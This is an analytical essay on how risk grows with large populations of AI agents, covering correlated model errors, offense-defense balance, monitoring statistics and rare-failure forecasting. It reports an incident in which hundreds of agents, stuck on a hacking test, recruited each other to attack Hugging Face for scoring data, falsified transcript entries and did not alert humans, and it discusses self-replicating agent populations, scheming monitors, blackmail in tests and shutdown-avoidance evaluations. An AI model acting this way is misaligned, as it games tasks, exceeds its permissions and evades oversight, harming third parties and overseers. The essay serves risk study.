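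For maxima, the corresponding idea is the extremal index, which Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, trace to work by Leadbetter. If one draw falls below a high threshold with probability F, then N independent draws all do so with probability F^N, as before. For many dependent sequences, the probability is instead close to

F^(θN),

where θ, the extremal index, lies between 0 and 1. The largest of the N draws then behaves like the largest of θN independent ones. As Lebedev (2020), in *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, explains, values above the threshold also tend to come in batches with an average size of 1/θ.

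For example, if each value in a sequence is the largest of three neighbouring random numbers, one very large number appears three times in a row and θ is 1/3. In the shared-flaw example, dangerous actions come in batches of about 100, so the equivalent of θ is 0.01. The million copies are therefore equivalent to about 10,000 independent agents, which give a risk of 1 percent if each has a hazard of one in a million.

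The extremal index depends on the tail as well as on the correlation. Suppose each value in a sequence is 0.7 times the previous one plus fresh noise, so that neighbours have a correlation of 0.7. Results given by Buriticá and colleagues imply that the index for the size of the values is 1 if the noise is normal, so the extremes hardly cluster. If the noise has a power-law tail with index 3, the extremal index is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. With the power-law tail, a very large shock is still large after it has shrunk by 30 percent, so it can push several values in a row over the threshold.

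The classical theory fits AI agents imperfectly because it deals with sequences whose distant members are nearly independent. Copies of a variant have no order, and the millionth is as closely related to the first as the second is. Lebedev extends the index to collections without a natural order, such as networks and branching populations, and finds that it can then exceed 1. The dispatcher example is such a case, since its copies are more dangerous together than the same number of independent agents. The link between the index and batch size can also fail. *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (2018) cites a sequence with an index of 1/2 in which the average batch, in the limit, contains only one value.

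### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured correlations between language models mainly by comparing their wrong answers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had ten agents, all running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, bet on two-choice questions about common misconceptions. The average correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, which makes the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 when the number of agents was raised from 5 to 40. The ten-agent market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 percent.

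The agents could see the market price before they bet, so part of this correlation may come from following each other. When Begin and colleagues ran Llama agents separately, the correlation was 0.59. Across four model families, also run separately, it averaged 0.68 for agents using the same model and 0.40 for agents using different ones. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

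Much of the similarity seems to come from preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers like those that people or other models have rated highly. For the Tulu 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI released at several stages of training, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. Accuracy also rose, so errors can become more similar without becoming more frequent. Developers would want the similarity if it meant that nearly every copy refused a dangerous request.

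Deployers can make copies of one model less alike. In the same study, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. Giving the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. With either change, the ten agents were still equivalent to no more than about two independent forecasters.

Different companies' models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. On a second set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate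 models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that models may become more alike as they improve.

This research is part of a wider literature on algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with up to 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model to interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if firms chose applicants at random.

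The job market is a useful example because it measures the chance that at least one model acts, here by offering an interview. If firms decided independently, between five and six of them would be enough to leave 20 percent of applicants rejected everywhere, so by this measure the 20 firms are equivalent to fewer than six independent ones. Some of the agreement is legitimate, however, because every firm should reject a badly qualified applicant.

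The same problem affects forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for averages, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an unforeseeable event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. The correlation therefore reflects both how unpredictable the events were and what the models share.

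Most studies treat two models as independent if they agree no more often than their accuracies imply. When Jo and colleagues also allowed for some questions being harder than others, the extra correlation between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

That does not settle the matter, because the method estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of the models being analysed. The correlation almost vanished in an analysis of only OpenAI's models, since the method treated every question they all missed as hard. It reappeared when the analysis included models from other companies.

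Agents may fail together because they share a flaw or because the situation is hard. The cause does not change the risk from a given population, but it greatly affects which remedies work. Switching some agents to another company's model may help if the first model has a flaw, but it will not help if every model fails in that situation.

A developer who wants models with different weaknesses needs a way to identify such models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much smaller two models' answers became when a program compressed them together instead of separately, since shared patterns make text easier to compress. They then removed the part of this measure that came only from the two models using the same characters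 equally often.

Pairs of models that differed more on this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten tests. Shared failure was about half as common in the most different fifth of pairs as in the most similar fifth, after correcting for chance. Differences in the answers' meaning alone were a poor predictor of shared failure. The measure requires few resources and no access to a model's weights, but a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation unexplained.

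### From wrong answers to reckless actions

It would be a serious mistake to conclude from the prediction market's figure of 1.4 that a million copies carry the risk of one or two agents. Catastrophic actions are extremely rare, unlike wrong answers to quiz questions. In the shared-flaw example, a correlation of only about 0.0001 between whether one copy acts and whether another does reduces the risk from 63 to 1 percent, and no test with 50 questions could detect a correlation that small. A high correlation between ordinary errors doesn't settle how many independent agents the copies are worth either, because copies with a correlation of 0.7 in the table were still worth 44,000.

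Quizzes also give every model the same questions. An agent that books travel and one that manages a warehouse meet different situations, so they may rarely face the same problem, even if both would get it wrong. Quiz results therefore probably exaggerate the correlation between such agents' errors. They are a better guide when many agents receive the same input, for instance when an attacker sends them all the same malicious message or they all read the same faulty document.

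Tests that involve actions suggest that dangerous behaviour may vary more between models than wrong answers do. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two tool-using models. Llama 3.1 often broke the rules even in ordinary scenarios, while Mistral 7B followed the rules in those scenarios but broke them much more often in ambiguous or complex ones. Two models are too few for a general conclusion, but a pair like this would often fail in different scenarios.

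Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several tests of agent safety on up to 22 models, and two quizzes of general and scientific knowledge. Three of the safety tests ranked the same 18 models in very different orders. Llama 3.1 8B completed the smallest share of harmful tasks, although it had the second-lowest score on the science quiz and wrongly labelled 96 percent of harmless behaviour as unsafe. Models that knew more were better at ordinary customer-service tasks but tended to blackmail people or leak information more often in fictional scenarios.

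These results show that no single quiz or safety score can measure recklessness in general. They compare models' overall scores, so they do not measure how often two copies would take the same harmful action. Models that avoided harmful tasks also tended to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), with a rank correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' knowledge. This suggests that part of recklessness is a lasting trait of a variant, which its copies would share.

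### What cheap copying does to the tail

Copying can make a population safer by letting one well-tested variant replace many poorly tested ones. Suppose that 1,000 deployers each fine-tune their own variant and run 1,000 copies of it, and that each variant has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least one variant is dangerous is 63 percent. If all the deployers instead used a single variant with the same one in 1,000 chance, the chance of having any dangerous agents would fall to 0.1 percent. The expected number of dangerous agents is 1,000 either way, because if the single variant were dangerous, all one million copies would be.

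Sharing a variant also lets the deployers pool their testing. If each deployer's own testing catches only half of all dangerous variants, 1,000 separate variants still leave a 39 percent chance that at least one dangerous variant gets through. If pooled testing catches 99 percent, the chance that the single shared variant is dangerous and gets through is one in 100,000. The expected number of dangerous agents also falls, from 500 to 10. The benefit depends on deployers using the variant as tested, because further fine-tuning or unusual instructions could make the copies differ again in ways the shared testing did not cover.

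A reckless variant is as easy to copy as any other. If one variant in 1,000 is reckless but has 50 times the usual number of copies, it accounts for about 5 percent of agents. This might happen if users prefer it for its speed. Counting variants would then greatly understate how common reckless agents are, whereas it would overstate this if users avoided the reckless variant.

The number of copies can also grow faster than evidence about them. Suppose a new variant starts with one copy, the number doubles every day, and each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe in the first ten days is 0.1 percent, so a clean record over that time provides almost no information about the variant. By day 21 there are about a million copies, and the chance that at least one has caused a catastrophe is 88 percent.

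## Whether one reckless agent is enough to cause a catastrophe

The example of the doubling variant, like most of those before it, assumed that any agent that tried to cause the catastrophe would succeed. In practice, the agent must be reckless enough to try, capable of doing the harm and placed where it can act, and everyone else must fail to stop it. The hazard of a randomly chosen agent is therefore a product of four probabilities:

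P(reckless) × P(capable, if reckless) × P(placed to act, if both) × P(not stopped, if all three).

Suppose that one agent in 1,000 is reckless enough, one in 100 of those is capable, one in ten of the capable ones has the necessary access, and defenders miss one attempt in ten. A population of a million then contains 1,000 reckless agents, but the expected number of successes is only 0.1, and the risk of a catastrophe is 9.5 percent. If recklessness alone were enough, a catastrophe would be practically certain. The premise that one reckless agent is enough therefore assumes that the probabilities of capability, access and evading defenders are not tiny.

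### When recklessness and capability go together

Each probability in the product depends on the conditions before it, so an analyst can't measure how common each trait is and multiply. Suppose recklessness and capability both follow normal distributions, and an agent is dangerous only if it is more than three standard deviations above the mean on both. A million agents would include about 1,350 that are reckless enough and about 1,350 that are capable enough.

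If the traits are unrelated, the expected number of agents with both is 1.8, and the chance of at least one is 84 percent. If the traits have a correlation of 0.5, the expected number is about 82. If the correlation is −0.5, the chance of at least one such agent is about one in 14,000. Testing the two traits on separate samples of agents would give the same results in all three cases.

The correlation between recklessness and capability probably depends on why agents are reckless. It may well be negative for careless agents, since more capable agents should make fewer blunders. It could be positive for agents with bad goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which AI systems became more prone to deception and misalignment as developers trained them with more computing power. The paper adds that skills such as hacking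 make an agent more likely to escape human control, and that skills such as designing weapons increase the damage if it does. Deployers may strengthen the link by giving the widest permissions to the agents they find most useful.

A lack of capability is also only a temporary protection. If progress raised the average agent to the level that the harm requires, half of all agents would be capable of causing it. If recklessness and capability are unrelated, the expected number of agents that are both reckless and capable would then rise from 1.8 to about 675, even if no agent became more reckless.

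### Attack and defence

Whether others can stop a capable, reckless agent is the most disputed of the four conditions. Bengio and colleagues argue that a single superintelligent agent, meaning one more capable than humans, could do immense damage by choosing an attack that is hard to defend against, even if friendly systems were equally capable. In their example, the agent secretly prepares a contagious, lethal virus and then releases it. Friendly AI might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing could still take months or years, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime. If infections doubled every week, one case would become about 8,000 after 13 weeks and 67 million after 26.

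Defenders also have to protect every weak point, because an attacker needs only one. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) call this the many-to-one problem. By Lusser's law, even a defence that rarely fails is likely to fail at least once over enough independent attempts.

The same essay points out that defenders have to obey the law. A security company may have few legal options outside its clients' systems, and a police force can act only after someone breaks a law, and only within its jurisdiction. A hostile agent could spread to any server it can hack and pay people with stolen money. Defenders have advantages too, such as legal access to money and staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. otto.barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain.

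Developers also limit how much defensive systems can do on their own. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that all the offensive systems it covers can take at least some actions autonomously, compared with 85.7 percent of the defensive ones. The defensive systems mostly handle low-risk jobs such as sorting alerts, because their makers want people to remain accountable. The gap is modest, but waiting for approval could matter a great deal in an attack that lasts minutes.

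But most agents have no laboratory, large budget or access to critical systems, and any agent that tries to get them may be noticed by other agents and people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that a policy of keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. In a forum comment, otto.barten argued that if people put many AIs in charge of different parts of society, those AIs would be as misaligned with each other as humans are now, and might keep each other in check well enough to prevent extinction.

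Some AI developers rely on a version of this argument. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that real-time protection against rogue agents will need powerful, aligned AI. Pachocki added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. According to a forum essay, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, cheaper defences do help somewhat, but innovation alone is unlikely to give defenders the advantage.

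The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. Bengio and colleagues have a superintelligent one in mind, while *AI as Normal Technology* sets out to describe a median outcome. A median forecast can be right and still be of little use for predicting what the most capable reckless agent in a large population could do. But the argument about vaccines does not prove the premise for agents like today's, because it assumes an agent that can make the virus without being noticed.

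### What would settle it for a given harm

Whether one reckless agent is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on the kind of harm, largely because defenders have more time to stop some harms than others. Suppose defenders have a 30 percent chance per day of noticing an attack in preparation. An attack that takes ten days to prepare has a 2.8 percent chance of going unnoticed, and one that takes an hour has a 98.5 percent chance. Once the harm begins, the outcome depends on whether people can halt or undo it before it becomes catastrophic. Nobody can recall a released virus the way a company can restore a deleted database from a backup.

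The risk also depends on whether the defenders fail independently. If ten monitors each miss half of all attacks, and their misses are unrelated, about one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. If there is a 5 percent chance that all ten share a blind spot because they run the same model, the rate is at least one in 20. Adding more monitors of the same kind would barely reduce it.

The useful evidence for a particular harm would be how long an attack takes to prepare, how quickly defenders notice it in realistic exercises, how long recovery takes, and how far one breach can spread. Little such evidence exists for AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but says many questions remain about how to shift the balance towards safety. On present evidence, the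 premise that one reckless agent is enough is most plausible for engineered pathogens, and much less plausible for harms such as fraud or data loss, which usually stay local and leave time to respond.

### Catastrophes that need several agents

If a catastrophe requires at least k agents to act in the same period, what matters is the chance that at least that many do. The table compares two populations of a million agents, in both of which the expected number that act is one. In the first, the agents act independently. In the second, all the hazard comes from the shared flaw described earlier, which has a 1 percent chance of existing and, if it exists, makes about 100 copies act.

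| Agents needed | Independent agents | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 100 | effectively zero | about 0.5% |

Independent agents are more dangerous than the shared flaw only if the catastrophe needs four or fewer agents. If it needs ten, the shared flaw is about 90,000 times as likely as independent agents to cause it. Running every agent on one well-tested variant can therefore lower the risk of catastrophes that a single agent can trigger while raising the risk of those that need many.

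As the number of agents needed to cause a catastrophe grows, the typical agent starts to matter more than the most extreme one. Suppose again that recklessness is normally distributed in a population of a million, and that a catastrophe happens if at least k agents pass some threshold. The outcome then depends on whether the kth most reckless agent passes it. That agent's score is about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean when k is one, 3.1 when k is 1,000, 1.3 when k is 100,000, and zero when k is 500,000.

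Widening the spread by a quarter increases an agent's recklessness more than raising the average by a quarter of a standard deviation only if the agent is more than one standard deviation above the mean, as about 16 percent of agents are. The spread therefore matters more than the average only if a catastrophe needs fewer than about 16 percent of the agents. A market crash in which half of all trading agents must sell depends on the median agent, so the most reckless one is almost irrelevant.

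### Recruitment

So far, agents have been assumed to act independently. But an agent can persuade, instruct or help others to join in. Bengio and colleagues note that AIs can collude without being programmed to, because collusion can follow from each one competently pursuing its own goals. They consider it especially likely between copies of one system, since those may share the same goals.

In a simple model, each agent that acts recruits a random number of others, following a Poisson distribution with mean R, and each recruit does the same. If R is below 1, one agent leads to a group of 1/(1 − R) agents on average, including itself. That is two agents if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the group may keep growing until there are no agents left to recruit.

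When agents act independently and one starts on average, the chance that at least ten act is about one in ten million. It rises to 2.8 percent if R is 0.5, and to 19 percent if R is 0.9. The chance that any agent starts is 63 percent in all three cases. So a single agent can still cause a catastrophe that needs ten, if it can bring in the rest. How many it brings in depends mostly on how easily ordinary agents go along, and little on the tail of the recklessness distribution.

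### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models. OpenAI invited the research nonprofit METR to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents stuck with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for each other on an internal system.

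One agent started the main message board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted on it. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read private data on Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent the same day. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the investigators picked out as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

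Wijk and colleagues found many signs of recruitment. One agent took over from the board's founder and handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents pressed others to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak found that 97 wanted information about the scoring, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up work, and 21 wanted to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

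The attack was a group effort and should not be attributed to a few extraordinarily reckless agents. Individual agents made the key discoveries, but the group reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Removing the board's founder might not have helped much, since other agents had set up a smaller board five hours earlier. Once the attack was under way, the typical agent on the board joined in. But these agents were a selected group. Most had found the board because they had an impossible task, and the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched.

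The incident also counts against the idea that other agents will resist. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a few others that limited what they did. They found between three and six that considered alerting humans, and none that tried. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million, so their silence more likely had a common cause. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and some of those that thought of reporting saw no way to do it. A population of different models with an easy way to raise an alarm might have behaved differently.

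The inquiry had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could cover, agreed on seven questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Their data covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

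A commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the impression of one investigator, Cotra, who wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The counts of agents and messages are much firmer evidence than the accounts of why the agents acted.

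### Thresholds in the size of a group

The incident prompted a model of what might happen if collaborating agents could also add to their own numbers. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, published in October, imagine a population of N misaligned agents that try to obtain computing resources and use them to run more agents. In each round, an attempt succeeds with probability p. Success adds κ new agents for every existing one, and a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost whatever happens. The expected change per round is

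N × (κp − μ).

The population grows if p is above μ/κ and shrinks if p is below it. If each agent works alone, p does not depend on N, so a million such agents are no more likely to grow in number than ten are. If they pool their efforts, p rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka use the formula

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much each increase in numbers helps. This gives a critical size, above which the population is expected to keep growing:

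N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10 percent, but growth requires 20 percent, so the laboratory would see the population die out. With β at 0.035, doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4 percent. Even so, a population of more than about 463 agents would grow, without any of them being more reckless or more capable than the 16 tested.

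The critical size is extremely sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured. Halving β would raise it from 463 to about 13,400, and doubling β would lower it to 86. The model also assumes that the mix of agents stays the same, that agents share work efficiently, that computing resources never run short, and that the fraction of agents lost does not rise with the size of the population. The last assumption is doubtful, because a large group should be easier to notice. If defenders removed agents 50% faster, the critical size would rise to about 21,000. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory and do not claim that any current population is near such a threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

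Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study a related problem in finance, where many firms' agents run on the same underlying model. They show mathematically that the shared model creates a minimum level of risk for the system, however many agents there are. Harm can also spread from agent to agent, and above a certain threshold it becomes a large outbreak. When agents defer to each other, each agent's behaviour depends on the rest, so the total harm is no longer a simple sum. If agents defer more under stress, they can fail together even without a common shock. A compromised agent can also persuade others, so separating the firms' technical systems may not be enough to contain an outbreak.

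Nagaraj and Lee claim that only prevention, not monitoring, can reduce the risk of irreversible harm. This follows largely from their assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That may be true of a payment that settles instantly, but not of one that waits an hour for approval. They describe all their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting the model to real data on agents and markets for later work.

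## Estimating the tail from tests and incident records

Nearly all the hazards in the examples so far were invented. Researchers can estimate real ones by testing agents before release or monitoring them in use. But a catastrophic action should be so rare that neither source contains a case, so researchers have to work out how much they can infer from a clean record.

### What a clean record rules out

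Suppose n independent trials produce no failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

and for large n the solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time, so statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

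The table applies this bound to a million independent agents that each face one more trial of the same kind.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Risk from a million agents at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | almost certain |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 95% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 26% |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 3% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

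A clean record of n trials is therefore weak evidence that the next n will also be clean. Under the bound, the chance of at least one failure in those trials could still be as high as 95 percent. The record is much more reassuring about a short period, because the same bound limits the chance of a failure in the next n/100 trials to 3 percent.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). No real conversation had triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. If the total was 30 million runs, the rate of top-severity alerts was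 below one in ten million per run, with 95 percent confidence.

The rate of top-severity behaviour could be higher than the rate of alerts, because the monitor may miss cases. The monitor uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read each agent's actions and written reasoning after the session ends. If it catches a share d of the top-severity cases in n runs, the bound becomes 3/(dn). With 30 million runs, the bound is one in five million if the monitor catches half of these cases, and one in 100,000 if it catches 1 percent.

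OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use, but it reported two encouraging checks. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, and it got a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code. However, employees can report only what they notice, and OpenAI said the sabotage test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects. Neither check would reveal an agent that deceived both the employees and the monitor.

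The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same difficulty with a monitor that looked for cheating in its own tests. It estimated the miss rate by running the monitor on cheating that staff had found by hand, and still treated the monitor's count as a lower bound. The share that monitors miss may also be growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

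OpenAI's monitor also did not cover every run. Less than 0.1 percent of traffic was outside it, mainly in custom or local set-ups. Out of 30 million runs, that could be as many as 30,000. Leaving these runs out would hardly affect an estimate of typical behaviour, but custom set-ups are a likely place to find unusual instructions and permissions, so they may contain a large part of the tail.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations agents will face later. Tens of millions of coding runs inside one company probably shared many models and instructions, so they may amount to far fewer independent trials. They also provide little evidence about other kinds of work, such as the hacking test that OpenAI agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face four months later.

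### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/n bound treats all harmless trials alike, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries than its tests covered.

The first step is to estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is about 0.001. Anyone who asked only once would probably record the request as safe.

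Jones and colleagues then convert each probability to a score,

score = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, 1 percent becomes −1.5, and 50 percent becomes 0.37. The score has no upper or lower limit, so extending a straight line through the scores never predicts a probability above 1.

With m test queries, the highest score represents the level that about one query in m exceeds, the second highest represents two in m, and so on. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit the line

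log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n. The predicted score is then −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back to a probability. The straight line is what extreme-value theory suggests for some tails of the Gumbel type, once the scores are high enough.

For example, suppose 1,000 test queries give a line with a = −4.6 and b = −18.4. The ten highest scores cover roughly the first two rows of the table, and the other rows are forecasts.

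| Number of queries | Score that one query in this number exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.0 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.0 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10 million | −0.5 | 19% |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the forecast is that the worst of ten million queries would cause a failure about one time in five.

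Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers.

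The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time. For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution using all the test queries instead of the top ten, and that forecast was too low 72 percent of the time. Underestimates are much more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

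The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of those errors probably mattered little in practice, because some of the probabilities were extremely small and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

Another experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closer to sampling different deployers. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a deployer) that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities. They then asked Claude multiple-choice questions in which one of the two actions involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how many of the 100,000 prompts would make Claude favour the harmful action, using small samples of prompts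 in which it never did.

This share is an exceedance probability. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 12,000 for the log-normal fit. A forecast that is off by a factor of 11 can still be useful when there is no other estimate. But all the system prompts came from one model following one set of directions. Real deployers are likely to be more varied, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what an agent does.

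Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have been too expensive. They also assumed that future queries would come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker who changes tactics after seeing the model's answers breaks that assumption.

### When the test set misses a kind of failure

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) split the forecast's error into several parts and explain why the method usually overestimates danger and when it underestimates it.

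Part of the bias comes from the fitting procedure, which pushes the forecast upwards for almost any sensible choice of sample sizes. This is partly because the highest score in a small sample tends to lie well above the level the procedure assigns to it, while the tenth highest lies close to its assigned level. The difference tilts the fitted line towards higher forecasts. This upward bias is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only about a third of the time.

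The shape of the tail also contributes to the forecast's error. If scores become rare faster than the straight line assumes, the forecast is even more pessimistic. If they become rare more slowly, as with a fat tail, the resulting error partly cancels the upward bias or can outweigh it.

The most worrying error occurs when a rare type of failure is missing from the test set but present in deployment. Suppose a type of failure occurs on average 0.15 times in a test set and three times in deployment. About 86 percent of test sets would contain no such failure, but deployment would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. The ten highest test scores would usually come only from milder kinds of failure, and the line through them could still fit very well. A rare subgroup of reckless agents hidden in an otherwise normal distribution causes the same problem.

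Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a collection of tasks at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and actual values.

A model can become more predictable by becoming worse, and early versions often did. In one illustration, a model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast gave the worst prompt about a 35 percent chance of extracting the password, but the actual chance was 93 percent. After training, both were 98 percent. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a task.

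They tested the revised method in two small experiments. The first used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a harder version of the password game, in which a few prompts contained text optimised to extract the password. Training with the revised method reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast, measured on the logarithm of the probability, about 60-fold. Ordinary fine-tuning to stop leaks reduced it less than 20-fold. Both methods made leaks far less likely, but the revised method changed the model's behaviour on unrelated conversations much less than fine-tuning did.

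In the second experiment, a small program had to find its way across an eight-by-eight grid. About 0.15 percent of the grids contained dense traps and the rest had none. The new method reduced the forecast error 14-fold, about the same as the 15-fold reduction from ordinary fine-tuning. When Schwarzer and Niekum also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, the reductions became 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for fine-tuning.

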